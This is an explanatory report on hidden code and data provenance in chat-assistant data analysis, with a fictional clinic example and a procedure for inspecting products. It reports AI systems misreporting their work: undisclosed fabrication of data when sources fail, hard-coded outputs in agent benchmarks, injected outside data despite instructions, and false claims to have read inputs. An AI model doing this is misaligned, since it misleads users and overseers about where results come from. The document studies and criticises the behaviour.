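# Hidden code and data provenance in chat-based data analysis

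## How a chat assistant analyses data and where its code goes

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can analyse data for people who do not program. The user attaches a spreadsheet, asks a question in ordinary language and receives a chart with a few sentences of explanation. To produce these, a language model (the part of the assistant that generates text) writes a short program, usually in Python, and a separate computer runs it. *OpenAI Code Interpreter* (Breuss) describes OpenAI's version of the tool and lists equivalents from Anthropic and Google.

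OpenAI's *Improvements to data analysis in ChatGPT* (2024) describes ChatGPT as writing and running Python "on your behalf" and recommends the feature to beginners as well as experts. The feature is convenient because users don't have to look at the program, so the people who gain most from it are also the least able to check whether the program used their data.

### One request, from upload to chart

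Suppose the manager of a library service uploads a spreadsheet of monthly loans at six branches and asks where lending is falling.

The file first goes into a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the assistant's code runs. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a guide for developers, the system automatically copies any file in the model's input there. *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a guide from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, describes how ChatGPT then reads the first several rows to learn the column names and data types. The user also gets a table to scroll through. At this point the manager and the model can both see actual rows of the data, but the manager may not see any again.

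OpenAI's *Using the Data plugin in ChatGPT Work and Codex* explains how a company can connect its own databases to the assistant, as an alternative to uploading data. The assistant then queries them with the permissions of the user's account.

Next the model writes code, typically with pandas, a Python library for handling tables, and Matplotlib, which draws charts, though it sometimes skips this step. OpenAI's current help page, *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, says ChatGPT writes code for "some data-analysis tasks", and Anthropic's *Code execution tool* says Claude answers some requests directly, including simple arithmetic and factual questions. The finished prose may therefore include numbers that the model produced without running any code.

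The code then runs in the sandbox, which OpenAI describes as a stateful Jupyter notebook. A Jupyter notebook is a document in which code runs in blocks called cells, and "stateful" means that whatever one cell creates stays in memory for the next. The code that answers the manager's third question can therefore use a table built by the code for the first, and may contain no trace of how that table was made. *Plainbook* (De Alfaro, Aubert and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more severe version of this problem, called hidden state, in which someone runs a cell that creates a variable and then deletes the cell, but the variable stays in memory. It proposes a notebook that always runs from top to bottom, so that every value follows from the cells on the page.

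The environment also cannot make external web requests or API calls (an API lets one program request data from another). Anthropic's sandbox has no internet access either. If the manager asks how the six branches compare with the national average, and no uploaded file contains that average, the code cannot fetch it. The assistant can report the gap, or use a separate search tool if the product has one. It can also insert a number that the model produced from its training, or generate figures. OpenAI tells users to upload the missing data or connect a source before they ask, but users can follow this advice only if they know in advance that something is missing.

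When the program stops, the model receives the text the program printed, any error messages, and a return code, which is zero if the command succeeded, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the run failed, the model can rewrite the code and try again until a run succeeds. A return code of zero shows only that the program finished, which it can do whether it reads its numbers from the manager's file or generates them itself.

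At this stage, the model has the code it wrote, but only the results that the code printed. If a program loads ten thousand rows, prints six averages and draws a chart, the model will write its explanation from the six averages.

Finally, the model writes its answer, and the system attaches the chart, which is a file that the code created in the sandbox. ChatGPT also offers interactive versions of some charts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026 introduce answers that combine text, visuals and small interactive tools such as calculators. These answers can begin while the model is still thinking or using tools, so a reader may be partway through the explanation before the last calculation has run.

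Anthropic's service returns the commands Claude ran, their results and Claude's text to developers as separate blocks. The renderer, the software that draws the answer on screen, can show all of them or just the text. In an older OpenAI interface, the *Assistants Code Interpreter*, which the company scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, a message held only the text and the files. A developer who wanted the code and its output had to request the list of steps behind the message.

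Consumer products usually produce collapsed code, meaning code that the assistant ran for an answer but that stays hidden until the reader clicks to open it. According to Coursera's guide to ChatGPT's tool, the code is behind a "View analysis" button at the end of the response. So the model works with the code and the printed output, while the reader works mainly with the chart and the prose. The sandbox is also temporary. OpenAI's developer containers expire after 20 minutes without use, and everything in them is lost, including tables that existed only in memory, so the code may remain after the data it produced is gone.

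### Where a number can come from

Ideally, the code reads the manager's file and computes a total, but two other kinds of number can end up in the same chart.

Simulated data are values that the assistant's code generates, usually with a random number generator, instead of reading them from a real source. In the library example, the line `rng.normal(4200, 300, 12)` would produce twelve reasonable-looking monthly loan counts scattered around 4,200 that no library had recorded.

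The nearest established term is synthetic data, which *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) defines as artificially generated data that tries to mimic the statistical properties of real-world data. That definition is stricter than the one used here. Someone who makes synthetic patient records to protect real patients tries to match the real records, while the line of code above is based only on the model's guess about what a branch library lends.

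A hard-coded value is a number that the model typed into the code or the page instead of computing it from data, for example `national_average = 5100`. Many are harmless, such as conversion factors or a budget figure that the user gave in the question. A hard-coded value is a problem when it takes the place of a measurement. *PRBench* (2026) had AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) reproduce results from physics papers. It describes agents that ran into execution errors and then wrote output files from hard-coded values, simplified formulas or manually fitted curves. The files had the right format, so the substitution was hard to detect from the final files alone.

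The model can also type a number straight into its prose. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), an account of building agents for earth science, describes an answer that placed an inland city "approximately 392 kilometres" from the nearest coastline. That distance was not in the supplied data. It came from the model's training and was roughly right, but a reader could not have told it apart from the figures that were based on the data.

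Data provenance is the record of where a value originally came from, and data lineage is the record of the steps that turned source values into a result. If the answer says that lending at one branch fell by 12 per cent, the provenance of that figure is the loans column of the manager's spreadsheet. Its lineage might consist of dropping the rows with no date, adding up the loans for each year, and dividing the later total by the earlier one.

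Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, make the same distinction between origin and transformation and complain that people often treat the two terms as synonyms. Usage is not settled, though, and they quote an earlier definition in which provenance covers both "the origins and processing of data". The distinction is worth keeping because either record can be sound when the other is not. For example, a program can correctly average, group and plot randomly generated numbers, but the result still has no real-world source.

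A number can also come from real data and still be wrong. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on papers written by AI research agents, distinguishes fabricated numbers, which no experiment produced, from misattributed ones, which an experiment did produce but which the agent's paper reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Similarly, if a chat assistant lists one branch's loans under another branch's name, the figures still come from the user's file. The error occurs later in the analysis, so a label reading "from your file" would not reveal it.

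Filling in missing values is a borderline case of simulated data. OpenAI's *Extracting Insights with ChatGPT Data Analysis* lists missing values among the problems ChatGPT can find and repair. Suppose the March figure for one branch is blank and the code inserts the average of February and April. Nobody counted that value, but the code computed it from real counts, so it isn't simulated data in the sense used here. Its origin is the file, and the lineage has to show that the code filled it in. If the code had drawn the March figure at random, the value would count as simulated, even though the figures on either side are real.

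The origin of data can also get lost between steps. In a harmless example from Anthropic's documentation, meant to show developers how a sandbox keeps its files, Claude writes a random number to a file in one request, then reads the number from that file and squares it in the next. Anyone who opened only the second program would see it read its input from a file, as a normal analysis would, but couldn't tell that the number was randomly generated.

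### Simulation that the reader knows about

Simulated data has legitimate uses. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) explains that people usually make it because real data can be private, or expensive or dangerous to collect. Software developers use it to find faults before customers do. The library manager might ask for a mock dashboard with a year of invented figures, or for a thousand simulated winters to see how often the service would run out of staff. Anthropic lists simulation among the tasks Claude runs code for, and OpenAI's page for its Data plugin lists "clearly labeled sample data" among the things a user can start from.

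Simulation is legitimate when the user asks for it or the assistant discloses it. The assistant is at fault when a user asks about real branches and it reports figures without saying that its code generated them, because the figures then look like measurements.

Generating data and hiding that it was generated are separable behaviours, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven language models three research tasks whose data sources were empty or badly insufficient, so the only honest response was to stop and explain. They ran each combination three times, for 63 runs. In one condition, the instructions forbade the model to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. The other condition removed those instructions and left the task unchanged.

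| Outcome, out of 63 runs | Instructions forbid stopping | Those instructions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with synthetic data | 36 | 35 |
| Undisclosed fabrication | 13 | 2 |

Removing the pressure hardly changed how often models completed the task with synthetic data, but undisclosed fabrication almost disappeared. The tests used models from around the start of 2026 in a bare research set-up, so the percentages don't measure rates for today's ChatGPT. The distinction between generating synthetic data and failing to disclose it still applies, so a product team could make its assistant much more candid without making it generate any less synthetic data.

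One response is to forbid the substitution. The earth-science team in *From FAIR to AWARE* did this after finding, early in development, synthetic stand-in climate records and invented lookup tables that falsely cited real datasets as their sources. A tool in their system that cannot reach its real source must now return an explicit failure and name the missing piece. Agents had also filled variables from random number generators when a download failed, so a static checker, which inspects code without running it, now treats that pattern as a hard stop. This strictness suits a system whose users never want invented climate records, but a general assistant can't refuse all simulation because some users request it. It could still apply the same rule to simulation that nobody requested.

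Disclosure of simulated data is hard to define. Yang and colleagues found that agents frequently admitted limitations in a dedicated section but left the main findings, tables and recommendations unchanged. A code comment such as `# sample data for demonstration` is accurate but even weaker as disclosure, because when the code is collapsed, the comment reaches only readers who expand the code and can understand it. Here, disclosure has to mean that readers of the answer learn of the simulation in time for it to affect how they interpret the chart.

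### What the reader is supposed to check

On one help page, OpenAI tells users to review the generated code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result, and to ask ChatGPT to show its method where the answer depends on one. The Data plugin's instructions add the source, time period, filters and definition of each metric to the list of things to check. These checks are good practice for an analyst, but on its other help page OpenAI tells readers they "don't need to be a data scientist" to use advanced statistics, and describes tables, charts and answers without mentioning code.

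One of the *Plainbook* researchers ran into this problem on a university committee, where the other members could look at a notebook's results but could not understand its code. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that even sceptical business professionals struggled to evaluate AI-made analyses, including when the flaws were not technical.

Anyone who designs or buys such a tool has to consider what a reader can learn from the default view, which includes the chart, the prose and anything else that appears without a click. The chart alone doesn't show where its numbers came from. A program that reads twelve monthly totals from a file and a program that generates the same totals will draw identical charts, so any warning has to come from the surrounding text or from the reader's own knowledge of the branches.

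A provenance display, meaning any part of the interface that shows where the data behind a result came from, could help readers who cannot evaluate the code. De Alfaro and colleagues designed their notebook on the premise that such readers can still understand data. If they are right, the library manager doesn't need to learn Python, but does need a way to trace the falling line on the chart back to rows in the spreadsheet, or to discover that there are no such rows.

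## Tracing how simulated data becomes an ordinary-looking chart

The clinic in this example is fictional, and so are its records and the assistant's reply. Its manager uploads a spreadsheet of 1,240 past appointments and asks a chat assistant whether text reminders reduce missed visits. Each row has a date, a patient number, a `group` column for whether the patient got a reminder, and a `missed` column. The upload system has stored the spreadsheet under a slightly different name from the one in the model's code, so when the program looks for `appointments.csv`, it finds nothing. It then carries on without the file:

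```python
import pandas as pd
from statsmodels.stats.proportion import proportions_ztest

try:
    df = pd.read_csv("appointments.csv")
except Exception:
    # sample data for demonstration
    rates = {"No reminder": 0.18, "Text reminder": 0.12}
    df = pd.DataFrame([(g, i < round(500 * r)) for g, r in rates.items()
                       for i in range(500)], columns=["group", "missed"])

t = df.groupby("group")["missed"].agg(["sum", "count"])
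print(t, proportions_ztest(t["sum"].values, t["count"].values))
(100 * t["sum"] / t["count"]).plot.bar(title="Missed appointments by reminder status")
```

In Python, `try` marks code that might fail, and the lines under `except` run if it does. Here those lines build a table of 1,000 imaginary patients, 500 in each group, and mark 18 per cent of the first group and 12 per cent of the second as having missed a visit. The last three lines count the missed visits, run a statistical test and draw a chart, just as they would with the real spreadsheet.

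Programmers often write fallbacks like this one. A weather app that can't reach its server may show the last forecast it saved, which is usually better than a blank screen. In this data analysis, it would have been better for the program to stop with a "file not found" error, because the model could then have listed the files in the sandbox, found the one with the odd name and loaded it.

Instead, the program prints 90 missed visits out of 500 without reminders, 60 out of 500 with them, and a p-value of about 0.008. The manager gets a two-bar chart and a short answer: patients who received text reminders missed one third fewer appointments (12 per cent against 18), and the difference is statistically significant. The answer correctly describes the table in the sandbox's memory, but the data in that table are simulated and have nothing to do with the clinic.

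### The finding was in the code before it ran

The headline reduction in missed visits is (90 − 60) / 90, or one third. The 90 is 500 × 0.18 and the 60 is 500 × 0.12, so the 500s cancel, leaving 1 − 0.12/0.18. Anyone could calculate this from the line that begins `rates` without running the program. If the model had written 0.20 and 0.10 instead, the simulated result would have been a reduction of one half, and swapping the original rates would have produced an increase of one half.

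The statistical test is calculated from the same two rates, so it doesn't provide independent support. A two-proportion test estimates how often a gap at least this large would occur by chance if both groups had the same miss rate. Pooling the groups gives 150 missed visits out of 1,000, or 0.15. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance gap between the groups, is √(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/500 + 1/500)), or about 0.0226. Dividing the gap of 0.06 by the standard error gives z ≈ 2.66. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.008).

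The calculation is correct, and it would be useful if the rows were patient records. But the formula gives the same result wherever the rows came from. That result depends heavily on the number of rows, and the code can generate any number of them. With the same two rates and 100 imaginary patients per group, p would be about 0.23 and the assistant would report no clear effect. With 5,000 per group, z would be about 8.4 and the effect would look beyond doubt.

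This program fixes the number of missed visits. A program that drew each patient's outcome at random would give slightly different counts each time, such as 97 and 55, which look more natural. The counts would still mostly follow the typed rates, so about three runs in four would give a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. In the remaining runs, the assistant might tell the manager that reminders don't clearly work, and that conclusion would also have no real data behind it.

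The patients in this chart are simulated. A manager with some statistical training who doesn't know this might object that the patients who got texts could differ from those who didn't, perhaps because they are the ones who gave the clinic a mobile number. That would be a good objection if the records were real, but here it distracts from the more basic problem that no patients were studied.

The two rates most likely come from what the model learned in training about how often people miss appointments and how much reminders help. Simulated results will therefore tend to match what people already expect, which makes them less likely to arouse suspicion. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, found at Carnegie Mellon University. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini fabricated diagnoses in 18 per cent of cases without the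 supporting images, using clinical assumptions based on demographics.

### What survives each handover

When the clinic program finishes, its code still contains all the evidence that the data is simulated: the failed attempt to read the file, the comment, the hand-typed rates and the instruction to make 500 patients per group. Each later step passes on only part of what it receives.

The comment, `# sample data for demonstration`, is the only plain-English indication that the data isn't real. Python ignores comments, so this one doesn't affect the output and remains in the collapsed code.

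The printed output doesn't include the comment or the original rates. Because the `except` line caught the error, there is no error message and the return code is zero. One remaining clue is that the groups have exactly 500 patients each, which is suspiciously even, and add up to 1,000 instead of 1,240. The model could also work out what happened from the code it wrote, which it still has. But the output doesn't show which branch of the program ran, and a model could write a misleading answer simply because it assumed that the file had loaded. One more `print` line inside the fallback would have prevented that.

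The substitution would be harder to excuse if the model's first program had crashed and the model had then written a second one that generated the patient data outright. The conversation would contain both the error and the workaround, but the manager would still see the same chart.

The model's summary converts the counts to percentages, which removes the remaining clue that the data is simulated, since "12 per cent against 18" could describe 1,240 appointments as easily as 1,000. The summary might begin "Across your 1,240 appointments", because the model can take that number from the manager's question.

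The chart's title comes from the last line of the program, which the model wrote before it could know whether the file would load. The title is therefore the same whether the chart shows data from the file or simulated data. Like most chart titles, it names only the subject, which here is missed appointments.

Follow-up questions take the numbers further from the code that made them. Suppose the manager asks how many missed visits the clinic would avoid over another 1,240 appointments by texting everyone instead of no one. The table is still in memory, so the new program just multiplies the gap between the two groups, 0.06, by 1,240 and gets about 74. If the manager opens the collapsed code for this answer, they will see only a subtraction and a multiplication, with no fallback or comment. The answer also combines the clinic's real count of 1,240 appointments with an invented gap, which makes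 it look more specific to the clinic than the original chart did.

Finally, the manager saves the chart as an image and pastes it into a slide for the clinic's board. The image shows the bars, axis and title but not the conversation or the code, so the board can't click through to see how the chart was made. The clinic's logo on the slide template makes the chart look more official than it did in the chat. By then the sandbox has probably expired, so even a board member who obtained the whole conversation couldn't inspect the table.

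An exported table can cause a different problem. Suppose the manager downloads the simulated rows as a spreadsheet and uploads them again next quarter for comparison. The new program loads them without error, and the data now does come from the user's file. Even an origin label, a machine-made tag recording whether a value was read, fetched, typed in or generated, would read "file" unless the spreadsheet included the earlier label.

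### Why the chart looks the same either way

The plotting library draws this chart from a title, two labels and two heights, none of which shows where the rows came from. If a second clinic's real records gave the same two rates, its chart would match this one pixel for pixel, so even a skilled chart reader couldn't tell which one used simulated data.

Charts that plot individual rows can reveal more. If the code had also invented appointment dates, a plot of visits by day might show patients arriving on Sundays, when the clinic is closed, or no dip over Christmas. Such patterns make the data implausible but don't prove it was simulated, and a reader has to know the clinic to spot them. Better-written code would leave out Sundays. Real data can look wrong too, for example when a receptionist enters a week's visits under one date.

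The manager sees only two bars, so the best chance of noticing a problem is to remember that patients at this clinic usually miss, say, 9 per cent of their appointments, and to wonder why both bars are higher. How often readers catch such discrepancies is an empirical question.

### Two users who noticed

People have reported similar substitutions in real use. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI chatbots lie to us* (2025), a column in *Science*, describes a colleague who asked Claude to collect and format some data from a website. Claude wrote a program to download the data and returned perfectly formatted results that were all fabricated. When the colleague asked why, Claude apologised and said the website didn't provide the requested data, so it had generated "fictional participant data" with fake names and results. As in the clinic example, the real source was unavailable and the replacement had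 the right format.

Mitchell's colleague noticed immediately. He had asked for the data itself, so he could look at individual names and results, while the clinic manager has only a two-bar chart.

A user of Google's Gemini had more trouble, according to a post on Google's developer forum titled *Gemini ignored constraints, injected external data, and failed to read file uploads*. The user uploaded a table of consumer staples companies and asked for a shortlist of five to ten, based on the financial figures in the file. The instructions included "Do not invent data, use only the available data in the table." Gemini returned a ranked list that included companies not in the file, such as those with the stock tickers MO and TSN. It worked from the file's real contents only after the user repeatedly demanded to see the exact data it was processing.

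This is one user's account, and the user inferred from the output that Gemini had drawn on knowledge from outside the file. The companies were real, so the case may not involve simulated data. But the post also describes a fault like the clinic's. When the user uploaded Excel files, the system often garbled the file names during conversion, and the model then couldn't use the files. Connecting a Google Sheet directly didn't help, because companies that weren't in the data appeared in the output again. The user eventually gave up on Gemini for quantitative work.

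This substitution was fairly easy to catch because the user could compare the stock codes with the list in the file. If Gemini had returned the right companies with the wrong profit margins, the user would have had to check every figure.

The clinic manager could also have discovered that the data was simulated by asking to see it. The first ten rows of the table have no dates or patient numbers, and all ten are missed visits because the program lists those first. The manager wouldn't need to know Python to see that this isn't the clinic's spreadsheet. But a plausible chart with a significant result gives the manager no reason to ask.

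Both of these cases became public because somebody noticed, so public reports probably over-represent the substitutions that are easiest to spot. Researchers who read complete logs can find others. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a model that was trying to debug its Python code and had not managed to read the data in a CSV file. While working, it wrote "If we had the CSV data, we could calculate it", and then gave hypothetical values as its final answer. The substitution is obvious in the log, but a user who received only the finished file would have had much less evidence of it.

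### How far a disclosure travels

So far the clinic's assistant has said nothing about the simulation. Suppose instead that it begins with "I couldn't read your file, so I'll use sample data to set up the analysis", then produces the same chart and the same short answer. This warning is true and in plain English, but "set up" suggests a temporary step, and the manager might reasonably assume that the real records had replaced the sample by the time the chart appeared. A few questions later the warning has scrolled out of sight, the answer about the 74 avoidable visits doesn't repeat it, and the board never sees it.

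A disclosure that is only in the code comment is even easier to miss, because the comment is in the program that produced the first chart but not in the one that produced the figure of 74 visits.

In both versions, the warning appears in one place in the conversation, but the numbers reappear in other answers and documents. The separate limitations sections that Yang and colleagues found had the same weakness within a single report. To keep the warning with the numbers, the clinic's assistant would have to repeat it in every answer that uses the simulated table and include it in the chart image, where somebody could still crop it out.

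The manager could ask whether the chart uses the real file, but the model's answer would be more generated text, and the manager would still need to see the rows or the code to confirm it. Claude gave Mitchell's colleague a straight answer to a similar question. But Mitchell also describes a writer who sent ChatGPT links to several of her essays and, after getting generic praise, asked whether it was actually reading them. ChatGPT said it was reading "every word" and quoted lines that weren't in the essays. It said it couldn't open the links only after she challenged it.

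Newer models seem better at admitting that something is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the task would normally require a search but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge this in its final message ten times as often as Astra did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model invents or misrepresents its inputs significantly less than its predecessors, but is about level with other recent models in leaving out important facts and failing to disclose its own shortcuts. Claude Mythos Preview, from earlier in the year, still invented content in about 6 per cent of prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for that model.

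The clinic's case is harder than a missing attachment because the file is there and the code suppresses the error. OpenAI's test also examines only the final message, so a model could pass it every time and the clinic's board could still see a slide with two bars and no warning.

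## Inspecting what current assistants show by default

In the clinic example, one click opened the collapsed code, which proved that the data was simulated. Real products differ in how easy the code is to find, and in whether readers can still open it a week later, on a phone, or in a chat that somebody else shared.

They also describe three different things as transparency. Code access means the reader can open the program that ran. A narrated account describes the assistant's steps in ordinary language, such as "standardizing the data". A statement of data source names the file, table or database a result came from. A product can offer any one of these without the others, so an inspection should record them separately.

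### A procedure to repeat

1. Write down the date, the plan, the device, the mode, the model and any display settings that differ from the defaults. A colleague on another plan may see a different screen.
2. Upload a spreadsheet whose row count and main totals you know, and ask for one comparison with a chart. Leave the row count out of the question, because the model could copy it into its answer.
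3. Take a screenshot before clicking anything. Note whether the file name and the number of rows read appear, and whether the model wrote them in its prose or the interface displayed them separately.
4. Count the clicks from the chart to the code that drew it. Check whether the printed output and any failed attempts are there too.
5. In a new chat, ask for the same chart from openly invented data. Put the two screenshots side by side and cover the prose. If nothing else differs, the interface isn't marking simulated data.
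6. Open both chats on a phone, and again two days later. Send a shared link to someone with a different account and ask that person to find the code.
7. Download the chart, the table and any slide or report. Open each one outside the product and look for its source.

The invented data in the fifth step stands in for the clinic's problem, because a reviewer can't trigger an accidental data substitution by an assistant on demand.

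Documentation can fill in part of this record, but it lags behind the products. In *32 posts tagged “code-interpreter”*, a collection of blog notes on these tools since 2023, Simon Willison describes a "massive upgrade" to ChatGPT's code environment in early 2026 that he couldn't find documented anywhere. OpenAI's training page *Data analysis* (2025), updated in September 2026, includes a warning that its recordings may show an older interface.

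### ChatGPT's code panel and its settings

An ordinary ChatGPT conversation shows the chart and prose first. According to Coursera's guide, which relies on sources from April 2026, users can click "View analysis" to open the code and copy it. The University of Maine System's undated *ChatGPT* guide recommends using the same link "when it appears in a response". If it doesn't appear, the reader can't tell whether ChatGPT ran no code or ran some without linking to it.

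On its own help page, OpenAI currently tells users to review the generated code but doesn't name a button, and its training page gives similar advice. The link was probably still in use in spring 2026. A live test is needed to check whether it appears in every answer that uses code, including those with the mixed layouts that OpenAI introduced in October.

ChatGPT has also had a setting to show the code by default. TestingCatalog's *How to Enable 'Always Expand Code Output' in ChatGPT*, another undated guide, describes a checkbox that opened the code automatically and a control above the code block that did the same from inside the chat. It recommends the setting to developers, who can already read code. OpenAI's current help page mentions neither control, and its release notes from September 2025 to October 2026 don't announce their removal. A buyer should assume the setting is gone until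 someone finds it in a current account. Even if it still exists, each user has to know about it and turn it on.

Sometimes the code appears in the reply itself. In March 2025, Willison posted a screenshot of a ChatGPT answer that showed the Python and its result, after he had asked the assistant to use Python. A reviewer who asks for Python in the test question may therefore see more code than the clinic manager would.

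The table that ChatGPT may display after an upload shows that the file arrived, but not that the code used it. In the clinic example, the manager could have scrolled through 1,240 real appointments and then received a chart of 1,000 imaginary ones. ChatGPT can also display tables that its code has created, and OpenAI announced in 2024 that users could watch a table update during the analysis. Seeing the clinic program's working table would have revealed the missing dates and patient numbers. An inspector needs to know which of the two tables is on screen.

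Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also had a Sources icon below some responses. OpenAI introduced it to show which saved memories, past chats and other personal material had shaped an answer, rather than to show the provenance of charts. The company warns that the list may be incomplete, and it doesn't appear in shared chats.

### What survives sharing and export

According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a shared chat can include the conversation history, a single response, supported images and uploaded files. The page leaves unclear whether the recipient can open the code behind an analysis. Sharing only a single response can also leave out an earlier warning about a number in it.

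In August 2026, OpenAI introduced personal share links for chats with Codex, its coding agent. The shared snapshots leave out tool calls and shell input and output, so the recipient can read the agent's conclusions but not the commands it ran or what they printed.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)*, employees can share data-analysis chats, but colleagues who open the link can't open the uploaded file. The FAQ also says that chats containing uploaded or generated images can't be shared, and that later messages won't appear unless the user updates the link. OpenAI's general sharing page, however, allows supported images and warns that workspace links can include later messages. Only opening a shared link from a colleague's account will show which description fits a particular workspace.

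In old chats, the temporary sandbox may be gone even if the code remains. Coursera says ChatGPT's sandbox expires after 13 hours without activity, so the procedure includes a second check after two days.

Exports keep even less. Charts download as PNG images, which contain only the picture. Tables download as CSV files, a plain format for rows and columns, which contain the values but not the code that produced them. Since October 2026 ChatGPT can also build a slide deck and export it to PowerPoint, PDF or Google Slides, so the clinic manager would no longer need to paste the chart into a slide by hand. Colleagues can read a shared Page, a document that ChatGPT can make from a conversation, but OpenAI says sharing one doesn't give them access to the author's private chats. If the code is in one of those chats, they have to ask the author for it.

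### ChatGPT Work and the Data plugin

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* separates Chat, for questions and quick help, from Work, for research, analysis and finished documents. When OpenAI launched Work in July 2026, it told users they could follow the agent's progress, change its direction and approve important actions. This gives users a narrated account of the work, but the launch note doesn't mention a way to open the code.

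After moving to OpenAI's combined desktop app, one user could no longer find a more detailed view from the separate Codex app, a live panel that listed the agent's current activity and commands. The user asked how to get it in the new app in *How do I show the live Codex task-progress view*, a question on OpenAI's community forum. This is a single complaint, and the panel may have moved.

Work also changes where data can come from. Willison found in July 2026 that the mobile app's code environment could access the internet in Work but not in Chat. If the library manager from the first section asked Work for a national average, the code might be able to download one. The chart would then have two sources, and an inspector should check whether the screen lists both.

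The Data plugin, released in September 2026, comes closer to stating where its data comes from. It draws on company-approved databases, and OpenAI promises in *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) that users can "review the evidence behind each finding" without writing queries. According to the plugin's instructions, though, users get this evidence by asking for it. OpenAI gives a sample request that ends "Show the data and definitions you used", and suggests asking which information supports a chart.

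The plugin can also start without the user naming it. OpenAI advises users who aren't sure whether it ran to ask ChatGPT, but this relies on the model's own account of what it did. A reviewer should look for a sign of the plugin's use that the interface displays automatically.

Administrators choose which databases employees can connect, but that doesn't confirm that a particular bar in a chart came from one of them. When a user publishes a dashboard as a website, the site also includes the data behind it. Readers may then have access to the numbers, but they still can't tell from the numbers alone where they came from.

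### Microsoft 365 Copilot's Analyst

When Microsoft announced Analyst in March 2025, it promised that users could view the agent's Python code in real time and check its work. In a Microsoft demonstration video, the presenter gives Analyst a messy workbook of customer revenue and asks for customer segments with a graph. As Analyst works, the screen lists its steps: looking for the right columns, grouping customers, standardising the data and searching for revenue trends. Clicking a step shows the model's reasoning and the Python behind it. The chart then appears with a summary of three findings.

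This arrangement is better than one long block of code in at least one respect, because a reader who is worried about the source can go straight to the step that loads the data. But the presenter opens the steps while Analyst is still working, and the demonstration doesn't show whether users can still open them after it finishes. A manager who starts an analysis and goes to lunch would need to know that.

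Microsoft's *Use Analyst for deep data analysis*, the help page for users, describes an easy-to-read report with charts and tables but doesn't mention viewing code. Someone who learned the product from that page might never try to expand a step. Sana, which makes another workplace assistant, documents that users can click a "Done" indicator after a task ends to see the agent's reasoning and the exact code it ran.

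### Claude and Gemini

Claude has had two features for analysing data. Anthropic's *Enabling and using the analysis tool* describes the earlier one, which runs JavaScript inside the app. A later feature creates spreadsheets, documents and data reports. When Willison tried the settings for both, turning on one turned off the other. A reviewer has to record which feature was active, because a result for one may not apply to the other.

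Anthropic's *Introducing the analysis tool in Claude.ai* promoted the earlier feature's answers as "mathematically precise and reproducible". Those properties are useful, but a program can have both and still analyze invented patient data, as the clinic's program did.

For the newer feature, Anthropic lets organisations choose whether Claude's code can reach the internet. The code can download a missing dataset with broader access but not with access off, so two companies using Claude may need different source checks.

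Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* explains that a public link leaves out the files the user attached. Charts that Claude made can remain visible, including figures from a linked financial account. A recipient may therefore see a chart without the spreadsheet needed to check it. A live test is needed to find out how many clicks it takes to get from a Claude chart to its code, and whether a recipient can follow the same steps.

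Inspecting Google's Gemini app requires the full procedure. The Gemini user in the previous section had to ask repeatedly to see the data, which suggests that the default view didn't make the data's source clear, at least for that user and version.

### Business-intelligence tools and spreadsheets

Business-intelligence tools let employees explore company data through reports and dashboards. Many of them use SQL, a language for requesting data from a database. An SQL query normally names the tables it reads, so showing the query also shows a technical reader where the data came from. A query can also return values typed into it instead of read from a table, but these are easier to spot in a short query than in a long program.

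Looker, Google's business-intelligence product, now has a chat feature that can write and run Python as well as SQL. Google Cloud's *Enable and use the Code Interpreter* explains how administrators can enable Python for forecasts and other advanced analysis. Google warns that these answers may vary more because Python is more flexible than a query language. That flexibility also lets the model write a fallback like the clinic's. Whoever sets up a Looker data agent decides whether to turn on "Advanced Analytics", so a reviewer should test the agent with the option on and off, and check whether either version displays its query or code.

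Looker's chat feature can return at most 5,000 rows per query, so an analysis that needs every individual record in a table of 20,000 can't get them from one query. A label naming the table would be accurate, but the reader would also need a row count to see that records were missing.

Spreadsheet assistants can leave their calculations where the reader already works. OpenAI released ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets in May 2026 as a sidebar that can build and edit formulas in the user's workbook. Suppose it calculates the clinic's missed visits with this formula:

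`=COUNTIFS(B2:B1241,"No reminder",C2:C1241,TRUE)`

Anyone who clicks the cell can see that the count comes from rows 2 to 1241 and then look at those rows. To use simulated patients instead, the assistant would have to put them somewhere in the workbook or type the result directly into the cell. A reader could miss either one, but both leave something that a spreadsheet user knows how to inspect. The formula also stays in the workbook when the manager emails the file to a colleague.

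However, a spreadsheet file doesn't always contain formulas. Willison examined the instructions and scripts behind Claude's file creation in October 2025 and found that Claude uses Python to make and edit Excel files. A Python program can write a working formula into a cell or write only the calculated result. The reviewer should click several totals in any workbook an assistant produces to see whether they contain formulas. If a total has no formula, the workbook's readers can't distinguish it from a hard-coded value, even if the hidden program calculated it from real records.

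### The record from current documentation

These entries come from product documentation and guides, so they are a starting point for live tests. A question mark means the evidence is inconclusive.

| Product | Visible without a click | Route to code | Source and row count | Old, shared and mobile views | Export | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Chat | Chart and prose, sometimes a table | One click if "View analysis" appears | ? | Enterprise links don't open the uploaded file; code ? | PNG charts, CSV tables | Coursera, April 2026; University of Maine System, undated; OpenAI, current |
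| ChatGPT Data plugin | Answer or dashboard | ? | Source on request; row count ? | ? | Published site includes the data | OpenAI, current; OpenAI, September 2026 |
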